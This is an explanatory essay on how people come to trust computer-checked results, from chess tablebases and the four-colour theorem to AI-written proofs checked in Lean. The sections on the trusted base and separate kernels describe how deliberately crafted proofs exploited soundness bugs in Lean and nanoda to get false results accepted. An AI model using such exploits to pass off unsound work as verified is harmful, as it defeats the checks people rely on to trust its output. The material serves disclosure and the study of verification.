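A queen beats a rook except in a few positions, and chess players had long regarded the win as fairly easy. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed a table for this ending and used it in his chess machine Belle. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against Belle. Even in the worst winning position, perfect play wins the rook or gives checkmate within 31 moves. Browne had fifty, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. He gave up the first game as a draw after 45 moves, according to DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle*. He prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, according to Rubery's *MARK RUBERY CHESS*.

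Two games are too few to measure how well grandmasters play this ending, but they show that Browne could learn from the first. He finished the second game with 16 moves that repeatedly left Belle in zugzwang, where any move would worsen its position. DavidMMIX recommends the technique to other players.

Experts were wrong about the result of the endgame with two bishops against a knight. Since 1851 they had followed Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz, who held that the knight's side could draw by reaching a certain position near a corner. John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, showed in 1972 that the bishops could force the defender out of that corner. He did not settle whether the defender could set up the same position in another corner, but thought it looked possible. Thompson's table showed that the bishops win from almost every position, though they may need 66 moves without a capture.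 Roycroft found the result convincing even though it went against his impression.

### Turning tables into rules

Several researchers tried to extract rules that people could use. Michie (1982) described tests of Ross Quinlan's program ID3 on the rook-against-knight ending. ID3 takes examples with known answers and builds a decision tree, a series of questions about a position that ends in a verdict. The tests used patterns that chess masters recognise easily but were "effectively impossible to program" by hand. Such a tree can give the right answers but be too complicated for a person to learn from.

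Ivan Bratko wrote tables of advice for simple endings. Each piece of advice gave a goal, conditions to preserve on the way to it and limits on which moves to consider. Another researcher later tested the advice mechanically. He proved Bratko's lemmas for rook against bare king but found errors in the advice for rook against knight. So even when nobody can derive a rule from a tablebase, people can use it to test their own rules on every position.

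The grandmaster John Nunn had more success explaining endings in ordinary chess terms. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books on more than twenty of the endings that Thompson had computed, and he was confident that authors would continue to explain endings in terms people could use. But Thompson's tables covered only endings with four and five pieces. Researchers called problems "ultra-complex" when experts had no effective concepts for them and could not construct any, and Stiller's longest wins look like examples.

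### Why people believe the tables

Each entry in a tablebase has to follow from the entries one move away, so a program can test any entry locally. If the toy table listed position 5 as lost in two half-moves, a checker would reject the entry because Black can move to position 4, where White needs three half-moves to win.

If every entry passes, the whole table is correct. From a position marked as won in five half-moves, White has a move to one marked as lost for Black in four. Each of Black's replies leads to a position marked as won for White in three or fewer, and so on until checkmate, so White can force the win. In a position marked as a draw, the defender can always move to another position that isn't marked as lost for the defender, unless already in stalemate, and so never has to allow checkmate.

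This argument depends on the distances. Suppose the toy table listed only results and wrongly gave 6 as lost for Black and 7 as won for White. Both entries would pass, because both of Black's moves from 6 lead to supposed wins for White, and White's move from 7 leads to a supposed loss for Black. With distances they would fail, because 6 and 7 would each have to be one half-move further from mate than the other.

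A checking program can contain the same mistake as the program that generated the table. Hurd and Haworth report in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that Eugene Nalimov's widely used tables passed such a check, but that the checker shared 80% of its code with the generator. If the shared code moved a piece wrongly, the checker would accept the generator's wrong value.

Agreement between separately written programs is better evidence. Nalimov's tables and those of Christoph Wirth contain the same number of mutual zugzwangs, positions in which neither player wants to move, for every ending with up to five pieces. De Man's statistics for four knights against two rooks, an eight-piece ending with hundreds of billions of positions, match those that Bourzutschky had generated. But matching counts do not test everything. Wirth's software assumed that the winning side always made the capture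 that ended a phase of play, so some of his distances were one half-move too long, an error that a count of zugzwangs can't reveal.

### Errors and formal proof

Most of the errors that Hurd and Haworth collected were ordinary programming mistakes. One generator, FEG, at first failed to record some positions in which a player was already checkmated. Since larger tables take values from smaller ones, the mistake spread to seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece tables before Bourzutschky noticed it. In checkers, Jonathan Schaeffer's team compared its tables with a completely independent set and found errors in both. The team also ran into faults in compilers, processors, memory and disks.

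Software can also misread a correct table. The checkers program KingsRow lost a drawn game at the 2002 computer world championship because its code for reading the tables was faulty, and it dropped out of contention for the title. A chess program that reads the distance to the next capture as the distance to mate may fail to take an undefended piece.

The strongest assurance so far comes from formal proof. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd defined the laws of chess, without pawns or castling, in the proof assistant HOL4, using about 60 definitions. The definition of a rook's move, for example, requires two different squares on the same file or rank, and a separate rule stops the rook from jumping over pieces. Hurd then had HOL4 prove that the list of checkmates was correct, and used each proven set of positions to prove the set one step further from mate.

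The proofs cover every ending with four pieces and no pawns, and the numbers agree with Nalimov's. The method could not handle larger endings because the sets of positions became too big to store in the compressed form the proof used. Hurd and Haworth thought that proving the generating program correct once was more promising, but too much work for anything less than critical infrastructure. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* describes a later attempt with a different proof assistant.

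### Complete rules and a finite list

Even a tablebase without errors is correct only for the rules and positions its makers chose. Many of the longest wins are draws in a real game because of the fifty-move rule, so the Syzygy tables mark such cases separately. Tablebases also leave out castling, which rarely matters so late in a game, but Hurd and Haworth cite a composed puzzle in which White can draw only by castling. De Man's example of White's longest win with four knights against two rooks starts from a position that cannot arise in a legal game, because two knights are giving check at once. He had noticed this, but kept such positions so that his counts would remain comparable with Bourzutschky's. The agreement between their counts is therefore not evidence about whether such positions belong in the table.

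These are small problems, because the rules of chess settle exactly which moves are possible and when the game is over. The number of positions is a much bigger obstacle. Adding an eighth piece multiplies that number by about 90, and a game starts with 32 pieces. Exhaustive computation helped Schaeffer's team prove in 2007 that checkers is a draw with perfect play from the starting position, but nobody expects the same for chess soon. The method can't be used in medicine, because doctors have neither a complete list of the states a patient can be in nor exact rules for what follows each treatment.

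## Proofs no person can read

A proof is surveyable if a competent person can read it through and follow it as a whole. Someone who works through a proof should become convinced that the theorem is true, notice any wrong step, and see why the theorem holds. Readers do not always get all three benefits, even from short proofs.

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border always differ. Alfred Kempe, a barrister and mathematician, published a proof of this in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. Such a map must contain a country with five or fewer neighbours. Shrinking that country to a point leaves a smaller map, which needs at most four colours. Kempe then only had to put the missing country back and colour it.

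If the country has three or fewer neighbours, a colour is free. If it has four, they may use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Kempe started at the red neighbour and followed the chain of red and green countries connected to it. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green, so red becomes free. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so the chain of blue and yellow countries starting at the blue neighbour can't reach the yellow neighbour. Swapping blue and yellow along that chain turns the blue neighbour yellow, so blue becomes free.

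Kempe handled five neighbours in a similar way, but he sometimes needed two swaps, which can interfere with each other. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Kempe's readers thought they saw why the theorem held, but they had missed an error in a short argument. Kempe's argument for four neighbours is still sound, and Heawood used his method to prove that five colours are always enough.

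### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois completed a proof in 1976. Where Kempe had considered single countries, they considered groups of neighbouring countries, called configurations, and drew up a list of nearly 2,000. They argued that any smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of these configurations, then showed that no such map could contain any of them. In the simplest cases, they showed that every possible colouring of the ring of countries around a configuration either extends to the configuration itself or can be turned into one that does by swaps like Kempe's.

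A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings, so Appel and Haken left this part of their proof of the four colour theorem to a computer, which took over a thousand hours. The computer worked through a finite list, as a tablebase program does, but the result covers infinitely many maps because the other half of the proof shows that any smallest counterexample would have to contain an arrangement of countries on the list.

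People had worked out that other half largely by hand, in hundreds of pages of diagrams and case checks. Ulrich Schmidt went through about 40% of it for a thesis in 1981 and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas later tried to check the whole proof but soon gave up. They knew of nobody who had independently checked all of the part that Appel and Haken had meant people to read. In 1997 they published a simpler proof with 633 configurations, which also needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which the proof assistant Coq checked the argument and the computation together.

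### Is a computer proof an experiment?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's proof required changing the meaning of "proof". Philosophers have traditionally held that people know theorems a priori, meaning that the justification doesn't depend on observation. But nobody had read through the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believed it because the computer's checks had succeeded, and they trusted the computer because of evidence that such machines and programs work. Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

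Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought people had much better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but he regarded both as appeals to authority.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people find out that they have one. In his view, mathematicians survey an argument to check whether it is a proof, but surveying it doesn't make it one. Computers gave them a new way to check without changing the concept of proof. This is a good answer to the claim about the word "proof", but someone who can't survey the argument still has only the computer's report that a proof exists.

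Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, accepted that the proof had an empirical element but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation has to believe that the method is sound, that the instructions carry it out, that the person or machine followed them, and that the reported answer is the one they produced. Even a reader who multiplies Cole's two factors by hand relies on not having miscopied a digit. The computer proof seems to differ from this only in degree. A reader can repeat Cole's multiplication in minutes but can't repeat a thousand hours of computing, though other people can run a separately written program on a different machine. Readers also accepted Kempe's mistake for 11 years, which supports Detlefsen and Luker by showing that reading is fallible too.

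Tyler Burge went further in 1998 and argued that a person can know a theorem a priori from a computer. People need eyesight to read a proof and memory to follow it, but facts about eyes and memory are not part of the justification. Burge thought that computers could play a similar role. He held that people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement presented as true unless they have a reason to doubt it, because such statements normally come from a rational source.

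This may work for a program like Appel and Haken's, which people designed to carry out a method they understood. It works much less well for a language model, which can write just as intelligibly when it is wrong. Once readers know that some of the model's proofs have failed, they have a reason for doubt, which cancels the entitlement Burge describes. These philosophers' views on whether the knowledge is a priori also don't establish how often a source is wrong, so a person could accept any of them and still want to know the false acceptance rate.

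### Referees who ran out of energy

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space (π/√18). Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of hundreds of pages of reasoning and about three gigabytes of programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After four years the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the paper in 2005.

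The referees' 99% figure was a judgement, since nobody had a record of how often such proofs turned out to be right. Hales wanted something better, so in 2003 he began a project to have proof assistants check every inference and calculation. His team finished in August 2014. According to The Indian Express, Hales says the work took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts. During the project, Hales and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, none of which invalidated the theorem, so the referees had been right to believe the result but not certify the proof.

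### A proof spread over 500 papers

Proofs written by people can also be too long for any one person to read. A group is, roughly, a complete set of symmetries, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. Every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved this classification theorem in some 500 papers, which total more than 10,000 pages. Most of the papers appeared between 1955 and 1983.

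Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, declared the classification complete in the early 1980s. But the proof for one class of groups, called quasithin, relied on a manuscript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Mathematicians used the theorem for about twenty years before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed the proof in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

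The longer a proof is, the more likely it is to contain a fatal mistake that every reader has missed. Suppose that each page has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing such a mistake, independently of the other pages. The chance that a proof has none is then 99.9% for 10 pages, 97% for 300 pages, and 37% for 10,000 pages. These figures are probably too pessimistic for the classification, because mathematicians can repair most mistakes, as Aschbacher and Smith did. Each part of the classification also had at least one author who understood it, whereas a proof written by an AI system may never have been understood by anyone.

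### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not named or released. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

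OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions. By its own count, it had formal proofs for 300 of the 719 remaining main results, or about 42%, which leaves 419 that no proof assistant had checked.

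Those first 17 corrections amount to 2.4% of the release, but nobody could have read the rest so quickly, so the true error rate among the unformalised papers is still unknown. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often its attempts succeed.

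The best later evidence comes from a small, unrepresentative group of papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a program in which one AI agent looks for possible errors in a proof and another judges whether they are real. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. Liu works with the tool's developers, so an independent replication would be useful.

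The eleven papers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, finding no fatal error among them would be weak reassurance. If 24% of all the papers contained a fatal error, a random sample of eleven would include none of those papers about 5% of the time. OSVerify also misses errors. In a test based on twenty research problems, a version running on a deliberately weak model accepted 42% of the invalid solutions.

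Papers by human mathematicians contain mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers theorems from 50 papers in the journal that published Hales's proof. In seven of the papers, the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. This shows that a paper can contain a real mistake without its main idea being wrong. The seven can't be compared directly with Liu's eleven, where the mistakes could be anywhere in the proofs.

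Many experts couldn't get far enough into OpenAI's papers to look for mistakes. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that other researchers found nonsensical explanations and results that people had already proved. The quality varied, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited earlier work better.

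An editor who throws away every unreadable paper rejects right and wrong proofs alike. In the terms of the first section, a and b are then both close to zero, and a rejection is almost no evidence of whether the theorem is true. This rule was tolerable for journals when a badly written proof usually came from someone who had misunderstood the problem, but it is a poor one for a source that can write a correct proof badly.

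### A 1,147-page proof in Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind physicists' descriptions of three of the four fundamental forces, exists as consistent mathematics. This is one part of a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million award. The other part is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", which means that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI did not release the written proof at first, but gave all 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists.

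On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Its members had checked that the formal version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Hales's referees had tried to read the proof and failed to certify it. These physicists accepted a proof without claiming to have understood it, because a machine had checked the inferences. (Ten days later Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the form of about 17 million lines of formal code and a short note.)

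The committee released the 1,147 pages later in November, after what it called "a good deal of controversy" over the secrecy. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, had argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result doesn't solve half of the prize problem, though OpenAI had implied that it did. Under the official problem description, proving that some limit exists isn't enough without also establishing further properties of that limit, which Woit says OpenAI hasn't done. If he is right, the formal proof may contain no errors and still prove less than OpenAI implied.

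Edward Witten, who helped write that official description, calls the proof a "very important milestone". The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, which Witten describes as very complicated but without obvious obstacles. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished that work by the 1990s. Here too, human mathematics had become hard for other people to follow long before an AI system extended it.

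### Solving problems without understanding them

The Fields medalist Terence Tao has argued that AI systems can damage mathematics even when their proofs are right. In a lecture on 9 October, he said that pursuing solutions alone had become "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", The Indian Express reports. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people through a landscape but are not their destination. Mathematicians often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the solution, and a machine that solves the problem early may remove their reason to make those attempts.

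Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, but Heawood used its method of chains to prove the five-colour theorem, and Appel and Haken later used the chains as part of their own proof that four colours are enough. If mathematicians in 1879 had instead received a correct proof several million lines long, they would have known the theorem was true but might never have developed the chains.

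Tao also worries about secrecy. He says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) offers some anecdotal support, reporting that researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers so that bots can't collect them. Nobody has yet shown how common this is or whether it will last.

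In *Slopocalypse*, Woit argues that mathematicians give each other credit for solving problems because a solution has usually required new understanding. A company that produces solutions in bulk can get the credit without providing that understanding. William Thurston made a similar point in 1994 about Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof. He thought the controversy over it reflected people's wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

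Others welcomed the release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the result on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Michael Douglas of Harvard, who also sat on the Yang–Mills committee, said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. *« De la pure folie »* (2026) reports that Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counted dozens of remarkable results. Someone who welcomes the release can still think that understanding matters, because people can study a proof after a machine has found it.

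They have already done so in some cases. People explained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within days. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians then checked and explained its argument. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 families from October for lemmas and constructions that others could reuse, but did not certify the proofs. If these tools are sound and new, the release will have given mathematicians some of what they hoped to gain by solving the problems themselves.

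Few people are qualified to explain the 372 families, and giving each family a team like the one that studied the Erdős problem would mean filling more than 3,300 places. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that opposes the use of AI in mathematical research, denies that the release advances the subject at all and has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Liu, who builds AI systems for proving theorems, thinks the people who explain an AI-assisted proof contribute more to human understanding than those who obtain it, and far more than those who build the tools.

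## Certifying a proof with a small trusted program

The physicists who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof without fully understanding it relied on a proof assistant, as Gonthier and Hales had. A proof assistant works with statements and proofs written in a formal language, where every symbol has one exact meaning. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each inference follows from the axioms and from theorems it has already accepted. A person, a search program or an AI system can find the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. In McConnell and colleagues' terms, the proof is the certificate and the kernel is the simple checker.

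Many mathematicians now use a proof assistant called Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

AI systems can write Lean too. In August 2026 Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2). The agents finished in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

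### A one-line proof

This line of Lean proves that "p and q" implies "q and p":

`theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Everything before `:=` states the theorem, in which p and q are any two propositions, h is a proof of "p and q", and the conclusion is "q and p". The proof comes after `:=`. It uses the two parts of h, which are h.1, a proof of p, and h.2, a proof of q. The angle brackets join two proofs into a proof of an "and" statement.

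Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean processes this line in two stages. The elaborator, a large program that users can extend, fills in what the author left out and translates the line into a minimal language. The kernel then checks the translation. It finds that h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, so the pair proves "q and p", which matches the theorem. If the line contained ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the pair would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject it.

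The author could also replace the proof with `by tauto`, which runs a search program from Mathlib. That program may be badly designed or full of bugs, but it still has to produce a proof like the one above for the kernel to check.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a check to mean what people think it means. For Lean, it includes three standard axioms. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection.

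Mathematicians use all three routinely, but an author can add other axioms, including the theorem to be proved. An author can also leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, which Lean records as an extra axiom. Readers can have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on, so these gaps are normally easy to find.

The kernel, the compiler that translates it into machine code, and the processor that runs it must also be correct. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a rigged compiler can plant a fault in a program whose source code contains none.

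Faults elsewhere in Lean can also matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof exploited a fault in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text, and Trail of Bits emphasises that the kernel's logic was not the cause.

Even if all the software works, someone has to read the formal statement and judge whether it expresses the intended claim. The next section covers how people get this wrong.

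### Separate kernels and the de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began designing Automath, an early system for checking mathematics by computer, in 1967. The de Bruijn criterion, named after him, requires a proof assistant to produce complete proofs that a simple, separate program can check. A sceptic can then read that program or write another, without having to trust the elaborator or the search programs.

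Lean can export a proof as a file of plain data, and programmers have written several other kernels that read these files. One of them, nanoda, is written in Rust. If a bug makes Lean's own kernel accept a wrong proof, a kernel written by other people in another language will probably not have the same bug.

Two bugs in July 2026 each allowed the kernel to accept a proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a person who can prove False can prove any statement.

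Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and Lean (2026) explains that a malicious one could trick the kernel if both ran in the same process. Such programs could already make Lean accept bad proofs in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

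The second bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no gaps marked `sorry`, but it relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled certain definitions that refer to themselves, such as a tree that consists of a list of smaller trees. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to their account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

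Comparator did not help this time. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that nanoda accepted the disproof too. Nanoda did not have the bug in Lean's kernel, but according to Lean, Kumar had also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda.

If two kernels each accept one wrong proof in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will accept only one wrong proof in 100 million. This calculation holds for honest mistakes in proofs, which have no particular tendency to trigger a kernel bug. But someone who knows of a bug in each kernel can write a single proof that exploits both, and if a third kernel is added, they only need one more bug.

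Kumar did not intend the deception to last. He revealed the disproof as part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle, a competing checker he helped write. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. The essay's author has nevertheless bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems.

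### Certificates from SAT solvers

Mathematicians and engineers also use small checkers with SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. If such a choice exists, it serves as the certificate, but otherwise the solver has to show that every choice fails.

For example, take these four conditions on a party:

1. Anna or Ben comes.
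2. Anna comes or Ben stays away.
3. Anna stays away or Ben comes.
4. Anna or Ben stays away.

No guest list satisfies all the conditions. A certificate could consist of two lines, "Anna comes" and then "contradiction". To check the first line, the checker assumes that Anna stays away and works out what the conditions force, without having to guess. Condition 1 forces Ben to come and condition 2 forces him to stay away, so Anna must come. Given that, condition 3 forces Ben to come and condition 4 forces him to stay away, which confirms the contradiction in the second line.

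In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for solving it. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. The researchers found a colouring that works for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none works up to 7,825.

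Anyone can check the colouring by going through about 9,500 triples. The negative result rules out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. The solver split the problem into about a million cases and ran on 800 processor cores for two days. Its certificate was almost 200 terabytes. Heule and his colleagues also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which others can rebuild the whole certificate.

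Most steps in the certificate are like the two about Anna and Ben. Some add a condition that does not follow from the others but cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. Checking all the steps still takes thousands of hours of processor time, so the certificate's main advantage is that the checker is simpler than the solver, not that it is much faster.

The original checker was an ordinary program that could have contained bugs. In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp used the proof assistant Coq to prove that a new checker was correct, then ran it on the 200-terabyte certificate. A separate Coq proof showed that the formula correctly expressed the problem about triples. In 2021 Yong Kiam Tan, Heule and Magnus Myreen produced a checker whose correctness proof extends to its machine code, so users no longer have to trust a compiler. They still have to trust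 the hardware and the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been the hardest test of Lean so far. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would mean the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be.

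On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17,374,215 lines. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace that technique, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", but he expected the Lean code to settle any doubts.

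The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies a theorem that was already in Mathlib under the name RiemannHypothesis. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

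`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1/2`

In words, if s is a complex number at which the zeta function is zero, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then its real part is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it has none in ordinary mathematics.

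Alpöge did not write this statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The communities say that experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it carefully. A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the sum above wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties away from 1.

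To check that the 17 million lines prove this statement and not a similar one, the communities wrote a file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that it exactly matches Alpöge's theorem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

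Some reports, such as CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, say that Alpöge proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The communities' statement certifies only the original hypothesis. Sutherland checked five theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that these theorems do not cover broader versions of the hypothesis for other L-functions.

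Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland's team reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of it on a machine without a network connection. The checkers then ran on the export, which is plain data, so a malicious program in the Lean files could not interfere with them.

| Checker | What it accepted | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | All 175,187 modules | Checked separately |
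| lean4lean | All 175,187 modules | Five needed a higher limit on computation |
| nanoda | The full export | Took about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | The full export | Took about 3 minutes; has a formal proof of correctness |
| con-ron | The full export | Has a formal proof of correctness |

The communities also list the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that two further checks with that kernel were still running on 22 November. This matters little, because the kernel had already accepted every module separately.

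Formal proofs show that con-leche and con-ron cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Nobody can prove this consistency without assuming something at least as strong, but almost all of modern mathematics depends on it.

### A shorter proof and an undecided prize

Almost nobody could learn anything from the original code. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments. Volunteers found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof, while the rest built the tools it needed. They tried to delete unused parts automatically, but this would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled.

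Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues then had Claude rewrite the proof. The compact version has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A second version, with about 300,000 lines of code, includes explanations for human readers. Lean's kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accepted the rewritten proof. An ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. When Sernau released it, no mathematician had yet read it from start to finish.

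Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) reports that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

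### Is one computer marking another's homework?

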